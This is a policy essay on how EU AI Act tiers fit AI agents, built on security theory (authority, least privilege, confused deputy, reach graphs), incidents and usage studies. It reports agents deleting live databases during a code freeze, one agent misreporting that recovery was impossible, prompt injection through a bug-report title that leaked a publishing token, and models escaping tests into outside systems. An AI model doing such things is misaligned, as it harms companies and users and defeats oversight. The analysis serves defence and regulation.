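A model's maker tests it months before a deployer creates the password that will make an agent dangerous. The maker sells to a company that builds agents, that company sells to the hosting firm, and an administrator at the hosting firm issues the password. The administrator may extend its permissions a year later without telling anyone. Businesses also have good reason to keep such details secret, and a maker that has published its model for download may not know who is running it. In the Code, the European Commission accepts some of these gaps in makers' knowledge. Signatories have to document how AI systems integrate their model only as far as they know, and their reports must explain their assumptions about future integrations.

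Defenders of the model rules can reply that a maker does not need to know the particular password. Agents use a fairly small range of tools, such as email, web browsers, code repositories and cloud consoles, and a maker can build realistic copies of all of them. If a model deletes the wrong server in one test out of a hundred, it will probably make similar mistakes at real companies. The reply is stronger because nearly all of the 30 agents in the AI Agent Index run on three families of models, so good tests at a few companies could improve most agents at once. Makers that sell their own agents can also see more of what happens after release, and the Code requires them to monitor their models inside those products.

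The reply is convincing about how a model behaves but less so about how much harm that behaviour does. A test can estimate how often a model misuses administrator access, but the damage from one mistake depends on whose servers the account controls and whether anyone kept backups, which only the deployer knows. A maker's test results also apply to the model as a whole, so they give the hosting company no particular duty to choose version A over version B.

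### Whether the rules cover models still in testing

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them, and fine their makers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the powers took effect. A year earlier, the chairs of the Code's drafting group had asked for 100 in the AI safety unit.

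Over the summer, models from several companies broke out of tests and into outside organisations' systems, which started a dispute about whether the new powers cover unreleased models. In September the Commission told Soares that the duties apply from the start of a model's main training until the company retires it (*Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, 2026). Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator on the Act, agreed that the AI Office had the legal powers it needed but said it lacked resources and political backing. The Commission has also acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an earlier escape in May, which suggests that the Commission already considers such events covered by the Act.

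Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, was more doubtful. He told Soares that the Act is product legislation, built around the moments when a company places something on the market or puts it into service, and that experts have no clear consensus about models still in testing. Harshvardhan Pandit of Trinity College Dublin questioned whether the powers would achieve much even where they apply, because a company can say it has shut down the offending model and is using another one. He therefore wanted regulators to spell out preventive measures, possibly including limits on internet access.

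The question of whether the Act covers models a company uses only internally predates the incidents. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, set out four readings of Article 2(1) that would cover such models, and tested those readings against the Act's exceptions, including the one for scientific research. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warned companies not to assume that an unreleased model is exempt, and noted that an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face breach.

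Both sides can cite the Code. Signatories promise to manage risk throughout development, including before release, which supports the Commission's position. But the full risk assessment is due only before a model goes on the market, and a voluntary code cannot extend the Act's scope.

By October the Commission's position seemed narrower. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), a blog post summarising a Euronews interview, reports that an anonymous official said the Commission would not enforce the Act during testing, but that the Act becomes enforceable if a model escapes and affects the EU market. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, called it "a bit of a stretch" to say that an escaping agent has been put into service. The two disagree about whether a company must choose to release a model before the rules apply, or whether the model's effects on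 the market are enough. If Scannell is right, the rules written for the most capable models would not cover the strong model in the thought experiment when its isolation fails.

The Commission has sent OpenAI and Anthropic requests for information. According to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026), one topic is whether the companies' models run in environments they cannot break out of. On 6 December 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that formal investigations of both companies could open that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing their replies.

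## Reach: what tools and credentials let an agent do

The weak model with an administrator password was dangerous because of what the password gave it access to. Listing an agent's credentials and the operations each one permits can therefore help a company estimate how much harm the agent could do, but the list is often incomplete because an agent can also make things happen through other programs. Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed, mostly while working out how several people could safely share one computer.

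### Permission and authority

*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006), a doctoral thesis on combining programs that may not trust each other, distinguishes permission from authority. A permission is a direct right to use something, such as a file. A program's authority covers every effect it can cause, directly or through other programs that respond to it.

In Miller's example, a program called Alice has permission to write to the computer's password file, and a program called Bob does not. But Alice copies any text it receives from Bob into the file. Bob therefore has the authority to change the file without having permission. Authority depends on how programs behave as well as on their permissions, so a list of permissions is not enough to determine it.

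The distinction applies to reading too. In Nicol's mailing-list thread *Permity* (2026), the computer scientist Alan Karp described a web page stored in a file that only the administrator and the web server have permission to open. The server shows the page to anyone who requests it, but someone who checked only the permissions might think the file was a safe place for secrets. Karp also pointed out that a program's authority changes when another program it relies on starts behaving differently, even if no permissions change.

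An agent's reach is its authority in this sense, and it is specific to one installation at one time. The same product may reach one mailbox at one company and the whole payment system at another. A credential the agent can't use adds nothing to its reach. For example, a key to a server behind a firewall is useless until someone opens the firewall.

Miller considers only effects that programs can cause within a system's rules and leaves out hidden channels. *Permission and Authority Revisited* (Drossopoulou, Noble and colleagues, 2016) later proposed formal definitions of both terms.

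### Least privilege

*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) sets out the best-known rule for limiting this kind of danger, the principle of least privilege. Every program and user should have only the privileges needed to do the job. This mainly limits the damage from an accident or error. It also leaves investigators with fewer programs to check if someone misuses a privilege.

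Version B of the ticket agent breaks this rule. Its job requires it to restart servers, but its administrator credential also lets it delete them. The hosting company could issue a credential that permits only restarts, and perhaps only on servers with an open ticket. The agent could still do its job, and the worst result of a misread ticket would be a few minutes of downtime.

Miller thinks it is unclear whether the principle means "least permission" or "least authority", and says the difference between the two is enormous. A company could remove every unnecessary permission from an agent and still leave it with far more authority than its job requires.

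### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes how a program can use its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. Hardy's example is from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could use a compiler, which translates code into a form the computer can run. The compiler recorded usage statistics in a system directory, so staff had given it permission to write to files there. The directory also held Tymshare's billing records.

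Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one customer entered the name of the billing file. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which opened the file because the compiler had a licence for that directory. The debugging output then overwrote the billing records.

Every part of the software had followed its rules. Hardy argued that the compiler "serves two masters", the customer and Tymshare, and could not indicate whose authority it was using for a given request. The code that wrote the debugging output was correct when it was created, and became dangerous only when someone gave the compiler the licence. Hardy's solution was to have customers supply a token that both identifies a file and authorises the compiler to write to it. Security researchers call such a token a capability, a sense of the word unrelated to the capability of an AI model.

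Semgrep's *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), a security company's blog post, predicts that AI agents will multiply confused deputies "at superhuman rates" and recommends the same solution. Agents are harder to protect than the compiler was. The compiler received the file name separately, so a programmer could check it. A language model receives its owner's instructions and a stranger's document as one stream of text, and cannot reliably tell which instructions to follow. Tokens would limit what a confused agent could damage, but an agent with tokens for two customers' servers might still use the wrong one.

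### Reach as a graph

Security analysts often represent these indirect routes as a graph whose nodes are accounts, machines and data stores. An arrow from one node to another means that control of the first gives control of the second. An agent's reach is every node it can get to by following the arrows.

Version A of the ticket agent can only read and label tickets. Suppose the hosting company also has a deployment program that makes changes to customers' servers, and to save time, an engineer has set it to carry out any change request whose ticket is labeled "approved". Version A could then trigger a server change by applying that label.

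| From | To | Why the arrow exists | Do the agent's permissions show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket agent | Ticket labels | The agent's credential lets it set labels | Yes |
| Ticket labels | Deployment program | The program obeys tickets marked "approved" | No |
| Deployment program | Customers' servers | The program has an administrator credential | No |

Version A has no permission to change a server, but it can cause a change by marking a ticket "approved". Its authority is narrower than version B's, since it can only release changes that somebody has requested in a ticket. But an attacker could write a ticket that requests the deletion of a competitor's server and contains a hidden instruction to approve the request. If the agent obeys and the deployment program does not check who owns the server, the program will delete it. Both would then be confused deputies.

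The company could block this path by removing the agent's permission to use that one label. It could also make the deployment program wait for a second approval from a person. Saltzer and Schroeder recommend this kind of arrangement, which they call "separation of privilege". They compare it to a bank's safe-deposit box that needs two keys, so that no single accident or deception can open it.

Requiring a second approval would reduce the agent's reach without changing the agent itself. Reach can also grow this way. When the engineer configured the deployment program to act on the labels, version A gained authority over servers while its model, credentials and stated purpose stayed the same.

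The graph is a simplification. An arrow normally stands for full control, but the labels control only the changes that the deployment program accepts. A more precise graph would show which operations each arrow allows. An arrow from outsiders to the agent would also need a probability, because hidden instructions do not always work.

### How hard reach is to compute

Once someone has drawn the arrows, a computer can follow them quickly, even in a graph with millions of nodes. The harder problem is that the graph changes, and the agent may be able to change it. Saltzer and Schroeder give the example of a user, O'Hara, and a file, X. To find out whether O'Hara could ever open X, an administrator must check whether O'Hara has access now, can change the list of people with access, can change who controls that list, and so on.

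Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976), in *Protection in Operating Systems*, turned this into a mathematical question. Their model is a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each object it might use. Each cell lists the rights that user or program has over that object. A fixed set of commands can change the table. Each command checks for certain rights and, if they are present, adds or deletes rights, or creates or destroys users and objects. For example, a command might let a file's owner give someone else the right to read it.

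A command leaks a right when it enters that right into a cell that did not already contain it. A starting table is safe for that right if no sequence of commands can leak it. Owners often share files on purpose, so a leak is not necessarily harmful. Harrison and colleagues therefore advise removing trusted users from the table before checking whether a right could leak to anyone else.

They proved that no algorithm can decide, for every system of this kind, whether a right can leak. Their proof uses the table to imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. Each row represents one cell of the machine's tape, the rights represent the symbols on the tape and the current state, and the commands perform the machine's moves. A certain right leaks exactly when the machine reaches its final state. An algorithm that could decide every case of leaking could therefore also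 decide whether any Turing machine reaches its final state, which mathematicians already knew was impossible.

Despite this result, Harrison and colleagues stress that people can still prove particular systems safe. One algorithm can check safety in systems whose commands cannot create new users or objects, although it may take too long to be practical. Another works for systems in which each command makes only one change, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, later found an error in the proof about how hard this last case is. The 1976 paper shows that designers can easily write rules that make it impossible to calculate how rights will spread. According to Miller, people often misread it as saying that nobody can ever do this calculation.

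Lipton and Snyder (1977), in *A linear time algorithm for deciding subject security*, showed how much easier the problem becomes with simpler rules. In their take-grant model, the permissions form a graph and only four operations can change it:

- **Take:** a program with the "take" right over another can acquire any right the other holds.
- **Grant:** a program with the "grant" right over another can give it any right of its own.
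- **Create:** a program can create a new object and have rights over it.
- **Remove:** a program can delete rights it has over an object.

Deciding whether a right can spread takes time proportional to the size of the graph, even if programs can create any number of new objects. However, the four rules cannot express many of the policies that real organisations want. *Foundational Results*, a chapter in a computer security textbook, describes later research as an attempt to find exactly where the boundary between decidable and undecidable systems lies.

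These results are about how rights spread, but version A never acquires any right over a server. Harrison and colleagues can represent indirect access as a right that appears briefly in the table and then disappears. However, an analyst would have to know about the deployment program's rule to include it. In practice, an analyst has to choose among several imperfect estimates, which Miller compares roughly as follows:

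| What the analyst examines | Can it miss indirect access? | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| The permissions that exist now | Yes | It ignores other programs' behaviour |
| Every route by which one program could affect another | No | It flags many harmless arrangements |
| The same routes, plus the known behaviour of some programs | No | Someone has to establish how those programs behave |
| The exact authority each program will eventually have | No | It is too hard to compute |

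Miller favours the third approach. At the hosting company, the second approach would flag every program that reads ticket labels and has access to servers, possibly including a reporting program that only counts the labels each month. Under the third, someone would read that program's code, confirm that it never acts on a label, and take it off the list.

This works less well when the program in the middle is itself an AI agent. A programmer can often show that a short reporting program will never delete a server. Showing this for a language model is much harder, because its behaviour depends on whatever text it reads. A cautious analyst would have to assume that the agent might do anything its permissions allow, so the estimate for a chain of agents moves back towards that of the second approach.

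### What researchers found in a real network

*Heat-ray* (Dunagan, Zheng and Simon, 2009) applied the graph model to an organisation with several hundred thousand users and machines. The paper studied what it called identity snowball attacks, in which an attacker takes over one computer, uses the accounts of the people logged in there to take over others, and repeats the process.

The graph had only four kinds of arrow. They ran from computers to the accounts logged in on them, from accounts to the security groups they belonged to, and from both accounts and groups to the computers they had administrator rights over. The data covered eight and a half days in March 2007 and produced a graph with 351,919 nodes and 4,516,176 arrows.

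Dunagan and colleagues randomly picked 1,000 computers that at least one person had logged in to during that time. From 981 of them, an attacker could take over more than 1,000 other computers. The researchers attribute this to the many decisions to grant access that had accumulated, each of which had seemed reasonable to the person who made it.

Their software then proposed arrows to remove and learned from an administrator's choices which changes were practical. Over ten rounds it made 9,000 proposals, 1,745 of which met the team's guidelines. In the resulting graph, only 41 of 1,000 sampled computers could lead to more than 1,000 others, a reduction of 96%. The exercise took less than three hours, not counting the work of making the changes.

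Simpler rules did much worse. For example, the researchers tried removing administrator rights from the groups that connected the most accounts to the most computers, and limiting each powerful account to a single computer. With both rules in place, more than 240 of the 1,000 starting points remained dangerous. Analysis of the whole graph found important connections that checks of individual accounts and groups missed.

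The study covers one organisation almost twenty years ago, and the researchers calculated the attacks instead of carrying them out. They also assumed that people would keep logging in to the same computers, which tends to overstate the danger. *State of Attack Path Management* (2025), a report by the security company SpecterOps on finding and closing such routes, shows that the method is still in use. The study doesn't measure how far a typical AI agent can reach today, but it shows that an account's own permissions can be a very poor guide to its reach.

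They also describe what a determined attacker could do. A ticket agent is unlikely to follow a path through five or six computers by mistake, but an attacker who controls the agent through a hidden instruction might take that path deliberately.

### Dangerous combinations

Some tools are fairly safe on their own but dangerous in combination. *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) identifies three features that let an attacker steal data when one agent has them all: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker could have written, and a way to send information out.

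Removing an agent's access to private data, its exposure to untrusted content, or its ability to send data out blocks data theft through planted instructions. Without private data, there is nothing to steal. If the agent reads only trusted content, an attacker has no opportunity to give it instructions. If it cannot send anything out, the attacker never receives the data.

Version A of the ticket agent already has two of these features. It reads text written by strangers, and it can see other customers' tickets, which may contain addresses or passwords. If the company also lets it reply to customers, an attacker can submit a ticket with a hidden instruction to include another customer's messages in the reply. A reviewer who approved the reply tool by itself would probably miss this risk.

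Willison gives a real example from GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. GitHub's connector for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of attaching tools to models, had all three features. An agent using it could read bug reports that anyone could write, open private code, and publish proposed changes. An attacker could therefore write a bug report instructing the agent to copy private code into a public proposal.

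Willison says companies usually fix such problems in their own products by closing the outward channel. They cannot do this when a customer combines tools from several companies, because no single company controls the whole combination. Some companies sell filters that they say catch 95% of attacks, which Willison considers a failing grade in web security. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of getting through, an attacker who tries 20 times has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once.

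Least privilege only partly solves this, because a support agent may need all three features to do its job. The list also covers only data theft. An attacker's ticket can make Version B delete a server even if the agent has no private data and no way to send information out.

### Reversibility and speed

The harm an agent can do also depends on whether anyone can undo its actions. Correcting a wrong label takes a few seconds. Restoring a deleted server may take an afternoon if the company has a recent backup, and may be impossible if it doesn't. Even an agent that reads data without changing it can do permanent harm, because nobody can make a stranger forget a customer's medical details once the agent has sent them out.

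A company can often make an operation easier to reverse without stopping the agent from using it. For example, the hosting company could keep each deleted server in storage for 30 days before erasing it. The agent's job would stay the same, but a mistaken deletion would do much less harm.

The faster an agent acts, the more damage it can do before somebody notices. Suppose version B misreads a rule about unused servers and starts deleting one every ten seconds. If an engineer stops it after half an hour, it will have deleted 180. A person making the same mistake by hand, at one server every five minutes, would have deleted six. A limit of five deletions an hour would make the agent's mistake no worse than the person's.

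Dunagan and colleagues also estimated how fast an identity snowball attack could spread. They assumed, in the defenders' favour, that an attacker can use an account only at the moment its owner logs in. Even so, from the median starting computer an attacker could take over more than 700 others within a day and more than 1,000 within four days. An agent with a permanent credential can act at any time, without waiting for someone to log in.

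### Expected loss

These factors can be combined in a simple formula. The expected loss from an agent is the sum, over all the operations within its reach, of the probability that the operation causes harm multiplied by the damage it would do:

**Expected loss = p₁ × d₁ + p₂ × d₂ + p₃ × d₃ + …**

Here p is the probability that an operation causes harm over a given period, and d is the damage in euros. If the agent performs an operation often, p becomes the expected number of harmful errors, which is the number of actions multiplied by the error rate. Reach determines which operations belong in the sum. Reversibility and speed mostly affect d, while model quality and attacker activity mostly affect p.

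As an invented example, suppose each version of the ticket agent takes 10,000 actions a month and makes a harmful error once in every 100,000. Each version makes 0.1 errors a month, or about one every ten months. If an error by version A costs €100 in delays and staff time, its expected loss is €10 a month. If an error by version B destroys a server whose contents are worth €2 million, its expected loss is €200,000 a month. Version B's expected loss is 20,000 times as high, although both versions are equally reliable.

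The average doesn't show how uneven the losses are. In most months version B costs nothing, but there is about a 70% chance of at least one error within a year, and a single error might bankrupt a small hosting company. Customers would also bear much of the damage, so a company that counted only its own losses would underestimate the total.

Leaving out indirect effects can also make the calculation badly wrong. The €10 figure for version A assumes that a wrong label only causes delay. With the deployment program in place, a wrong label could approve the deletion of a server. If this happens in one of every thousand errors, version A's expected loss rises from €10 to about €210 a month. An analyst who looked only at version A's permissions would have no reason to include the extra €200.

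### Whether the error rates are really equal

The comparison assumes that both versions have the same error rate and that every error by version B destroys a server. Neither is likely to be exactly true. A company would presumably take more care with an agent that can delete servers, and most of version B's actions would probably still be reading and labelling tickets. The table shows how much the result for version B changes under different assumptions.

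| Assumption about version B | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|
| One error in 100,000 actions, each costing €2 million | €200,000 |
| The same, but only 1 error in 100 destroys a server and the rest cost €100 | About €2,010 |
| Every error would destroy a server, but a reviewer stops 99 out of 100 | €2,000 |
| Every error would destroy a server, but two independent reviewers each stop 99 out of 100 | €20 |
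| The task is harder, so errors are ten times as frequent and each costs €2 million | €2 million |

Under the more favourable assumptions, two independent reviewers reduce version B's expected loss to only twice version A's, before counting the cost of the reviews. So an agent with a large reach does not necessarily have a large expected loss, and a fair assessment has to consider the safeguards around it.

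To bring version B's expected loss down to €10 a month through better reliability alone, the company would need an error rate of one in two billion actions. At 10,000 actions a month, that is about one error every 16,700 years. No company could confirm such a rate by watching the agent work, so it would have to limit what the agent can do or check its actions.

Version B's error rate could also be higher than version A's, because choosing the right server to restart is probably harder than choosing a label. Attackers have more reason to target version B, and they will choose the most valuable server within reach rather than one at random. Tests on ordinary tickets would therefore underestimate the danger.

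The benefit of reviewers depends on their independence, which is also why Saltzer and Schroeder want different people or programs to hold the two keys. If both reviewers rely on the agent's own summary of a ticket, one misleading summary can fool both. A person who has to approve hundreds of restarts a day may start approving them without reading, which would move the expected loss back towards €200,000.

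## Incidents and measurements: how far purpose and reach come apart

The invented ticket agent shows that an agent with a modest purpose can have a wide reach, but we need evidence from real agents to know how often this happens. Incidents show what particular agents could reach when something went wrong, and studies of ordinary use show what agents do the rest of the time.

### Five incidents outside the high-risk class

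| Product and date | Stated purpose | Access that mattered | Immediate cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replit's agent, July 2025 | Building a web app | The app's live database | Agent error |
| Drift, August 2025 | Chatting with sales prospects | Tokens for customers' Salesforce accounts and other services | Theft of the tokens |
| Amazon's Kiro, December 2025 | Writing and changing software | An operator-level role on a live cloud system | Agent error, or user error according to Amazon |
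| Cline's triage bot, February 2026 | Sorting bug reports | A route to the token for publishing Cline's software | Manipulation by an outsider |
| Cursor at PocketOS, April 2026 | Writing and changing software | A token that could delete everything in a hosting account | Agent error |

Probably none of the five would be high-risk under the Commission's draft guidelines. Annex III lists neither sales chat nor programming, and sorting bug reports closely resembles the trouble-ticket management that the Commission expressly excludes. Kiro comes closest to being high-risk because cloud computing is a listed sector, but a tool for changing software does not directly protect a data centre. At most, transparency duties would apply. This assessment concerns similar products in future, since the high-risk duties for Annex III uses do not start until December 2027.

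### When the agent makes the mistake

In July 2025 the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was building an app with the coding agent from Replit, a software development platform. *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, a University of Alicante blog post, quotes a press report that said the app and its database of business contacts were both on Replit. Fortune (2025) reported that the agent deleted the live database during a code freeze, an order to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and more than 1,190 companies.

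The agent evidently still had permission to delete the data, whatever its instructions were. It then wrongly reported that restoring an earlier version would not work, but Lemkin recovered the data manually. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable and wrote that it "should never be possible". Masad was objecting that an agent working in development could touch live data at all.

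Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud business, had a comparable failure in December 2025, though accounts conflict. The Standard, citing the Financial Times, described a 13-hour interruption after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make changes. Kiro's solution was to "delete and recreate the environment". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* adds that the company's AI tools reportedly had operator-level permissions and that nobody had to review their changes first. The Financial Times also reported a second outage involving an AI tool.

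Amazon rejected much of this. It blamed a misconfigured role, which it classed as user error, and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual change. The interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which shows customers their spending, in one of Amazon's 39 regions. Amazon received no customer inquiries about it, and called the claim that a second event had affected its cloud business "entirely false".

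In both accounts, Kiro had more access than it should have had. Amazon attributes the incident to the access settings, which supports the critics of purpose-based tiers on one point. But it also supports their opponents, because if the problem was an ordinary configuration mistake, ordinary security practice might have prevented it without any new legal tier.

The most serious of the three agent errors happened at PocketOS, which makes software that car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. Its founder, Jer Crane, wrote that the coding agent Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's live database and all its volume-level backups. The agent sent a single request to PocketOS's hosting company, Railway, and the deletion took nine seconds. The token it used had been created for managing web domains but could also delete live data.

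Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) reports that the agent had found a long-lived token, valid for the whole account, on a developer's machine. Mahmoud Abdelwahab wrote on Railway's blog that the company's API had always carried out any command with valid credentials. Users who deleted data through Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo it, but deletions through the API had no such grace period.

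Nobody seems to have issued this token to the agent. An administrator who listed only the credentials set up for Cursor would have missed it and underestimated the agent's reach. An agent that can read the files on a developer's machine in effect holds every password stored there in readable form.

Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* reports that Railway eventually recovered everything, although it had at first suggested that it could not. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season, destroying months of work that may not have been recovered.

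An unreliable agent does much less damage if it controls very little. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had Claude run an office vending machine, choosing the stock and setting the prices. At the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, the system lost over $1,000, gave away a PlayStation 5 and ordered live fish. Users could easily exploit its decisions, but Gardhouse and colleagues call the financial losses trivial. The agent's access roughly matched its job, so even frequent errors cost little.

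### When an outsider takes control

Cline makes a coding agent that programmers can download from npm, a public library of software packages. The project used an AI bot to sort incoming bug reports, which is almost exactly the job of version A of the ticket agent. grith.ai's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) describes how an attacker put an instruction in the title of a bug report. The bot followed it, and the attacker obtained the token for publishing Cline's package.

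On 17 February 2026 an unauthorised version of the package appeared on npm. It installed OpenClaw, a separate AI agent, on the computer of anyone who downloaded it. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this version was available for about eight hours, and grith.ai counted roughly 4,000 downloads in that time.

Cline says the release delivered no malicious code and never affected its code editor extensions. In its account, grith.ai is more alarmed, because OpenClaw had full access to each machine and the owners had not agreed to install it. The two accounts are compatible, because the attacker was able to put software of their choice on thousands of computers, and Cline found nothing harmful in the software they chose.

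A list of the bot's own permissions would have been little help in predicting this outcome. The damage spread from the bot to the publishing token, from the token to the package, and from the package to the computers of strangers who used it. A reach graph shows each of these steps as an arrow.

### When someone steals the credential

The Drift case affected far more organisations, and the AI did nothing wrong. Drift is an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, a sales software company. Many businesses had used tokens to connect it to their Salesforce accounts, which store customer records. In *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker had used these tokens to export large volumes of data from 8 to at least 18 August 2025. Google, where the researchers work, told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more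 than 700 potentially affected organisations.

The attacker mainly wanted more credentials. After copying records such as support cases, they searched the copies for passwords and keys to Amazon's cloud and to Snowflake, a data storage service. If a support case contained a working key, the attacker could get from Drift, a sales chat tool, to a company's servers. A customer connecting Drift to Salesforce would have had no reason to list those servers among the things Drift could reach.

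Salesloft first indicated that the theft had not affected customers who did not use the Salesforce connection. On 28 August Larsen and colleagues confirmed that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had read messages in a very small number of Google accounts. These tokens gave much narrower access than the Salesforce tokens. Each opened only accounts that someone had specifically connected to Drift, not other accounts at the same company.

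This case is good evidence about reach but poor evidence about agents, because the theft would have worked just as well if Drift had been a simple contact form with the same tokens. In a similar breach in June 2026, attackers used one forgotten Salesforce token associated with Klue, a tool for tracking competitors, to get into about ten companies, including the security firms Huntress and Recorded Future (Antipov, 2026, *Один забытый токен Salesforce — и хакеры разом вскрыли десяток крупнейших компаний*). It is unclear whether AI had any role in that breach. Lawmakers who raised the tier of AI agents because of such thefts would have to explain why ordinary software with the same tokens should not move to a higher tier too.

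*Rogue OpenAI Agent Hit More Than One Target, New Disclosures Show* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that models under test also entered real companies' systems in 2026, and that one OpenAI agent reached four public services besides Hugging Face. Such tests often involve hacking tasks, so they are weak evidence about products with modest purposes.

### What the companies changed afterwards

The repairs are informative because the companies knew their own systems and wanted to avoid another incident.

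- Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its tools for restoring data, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change code.
- Amazon made review by a colleague mandatory for access to live systems.
- Railway gave programs the same 48-hour period for undoing a deletion that people already had.
- Cline revoked the stolen token and switched to a publishing method that verifies the identity of the system making each release.
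- Salesloft and Salesforce revoked every active Drift token on 20 August 2025.

These repairs all limit what someone can do with the product's access or make the result easier to undo, but they don't change what the product is for. An agent's tier under Annex III would therefore stay the same even if the repairs removed most of the danger. Purpose-based tiers can fail to reflect a reduction in risk, just as they fail to reflect a new risk.

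However, none of the companies published failure rates from before and after the repairs, so the repairs show what engineers thought would help, but not how much it helped.

### Tests with three file tools

Laboratory tests can vary an agent's surroundings more systematically. In *Boiling the Frog*, Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues (2026) ran 157 scenarios, each in an isolated copy of an office workspace where the agent had only three tools, for listing folders, reading files and writing files. In the attack scenarios, a simulated employee began with harmless editing requests and later made a dangerous one. The researchers counted a failure only if the agent left a file in an unsafe state they had defined beforehand.

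Across nine models, 44.4% of the attacks succeeded. The success rate was lowest against Claude Haiku 4.5, at 20.5%, and highest against Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, at 92.9%. The agents rejected only five of 1,020 harmless control cases.

The files included access records and monitoring rules, even though the three tools sound harmless. An agent could change other people's access by editing a list of who may enter a system, much as version A of the ticket agent could release a server change with a label.

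The scoring rule also means that an agent without the writing tool would have had a failure rate of zero, however bad its model, but it couldn't have done the legitimate editing either. Bisconti and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they ran GPT-5.3 inside Codex, different software for connecting the model to its tools. Unsafe outcomes fell to 3.8%, but the model also completed less of the harmless work. They warn that an agent that does nothing is safe "only in a trivial sense".

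These rates come from deliberate attacks on models that newer ones have since surpassed, so a company cannot use them to estimate how often its agent will fail in ordinary work. The researchers also did not remove permissions one at a time. A direct test of least privilege would keep the model and the tasks fixed, narrow the agent's permissions step by step, and count the successful attacks and completed tasks at each step.

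### What agents do in ordinary use

The best evidence against the critics comes from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). The researchers randomly sampled 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents had made through Anthropic's public API. Claude then judged each call from its context, including the instructions and the conversation so far.

| What Claude judged | Share of tool calls |
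|---|---|
| The action appeared irreversible, such as an email to a customer | 0.8% |
| The agent appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval | 80% |
| A human appeared to be involved in some way | 73% |

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy, and the researchers averaged the scores for groups of similar actions. Actions with high autonomy often had low risk. Automatic meeting reminders averaged 7.6 for autonomy but only 1.7 for risk, and the agents that triaged customer service requests scored above 6 for autonomy. Average risk was higher for deploying fixes to live websites (3.6) and retrieving patients' medical records (4.4). The group with the highest average risk, at 6.0, involved stealing access keys, though Anthropic suspects that many of the calls in groups like this came from security tests.

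On these numbers, most agent activity is harmless, and a regulator who had read only about the PocketOS and Replit incidents would greatly overestimate how often agents do harm. Expensive duties for every agent with a credential would fall mostly on agents that send meeting reminders or make small code edits.

The 0.8% is still about 8,000 actions in the sample. At that rate, an agent making 10,000 tool calls a month would take 80 irreversible actions. Nearly all of them might be correct, since sending the right email to the right customer is also irreversible.

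A more basic difficulty is that Anthropic measured what agents did, while reach is about what they *could* do. Version B of the ticket agent might spend a month labelling tickets without touching a server. Its tool calls would look exactly like version A's, although it could have deleted every customer's data at any time. If an agent makes 1,000 harmless calls and then deletes a company's database, only about 0.1% of its actions are irreversible, well below the average in Anthropic's sample.

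Whether an action is reversible can also depend on another company's settings. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was immediate and final under Railway's rules in April 2026. By 1 May, the same request could be undone within 48 hours, with no change needed to the agent or its token.

### How much human involvement protects

Anthropic treats its figures on human involvement as upper bounds because manual checks showed that Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Some form of human involvement appeared in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing one line of code, but in only 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, where it might matter more.

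Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. New users let the agent work without approving each action themselves in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% among people who had used it around 750 times. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (the stretches of work between its starting and stopping), compared with 5% for new users. The researchers infer that people move from approving each step to watching and intervening, and argue against laws that would require a human to approve every action.

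Supervising an agent works best when a mistake takes several minutes to unfold. The PocketOS deletion took one request and nine seconds, while the median turn in Claude Code lasts around 45 seconds, so an engineer could have seen the deletion happen and still been too late to stop it. For such actions, requiring approval beforehand or allowing time to undo them protects a company better than supervision.

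The longest unsupervised stretches were also getting longer. In early October 2025, only one turn in a thousand lasted more than about 25 minutes. By January 2026, the longest one in a thousand lasted more than 45 minutes. The study's data end in early 2026, and Anthropic expected both riskier and more autonomous uses to become more common as agents spread beyond programming.

### What share of agents is mismatched

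A mismatched agent has a purpose that keeps it out of the high-risk class but has access to something it could badly damage. Purposes outside the high-risk class appear to be common. Annex III does not list software engineering, which accounted for nearly half of the tool calls in Anthropic's sample. It also does not list customer service or sales, which contributed a few percentage points at most.

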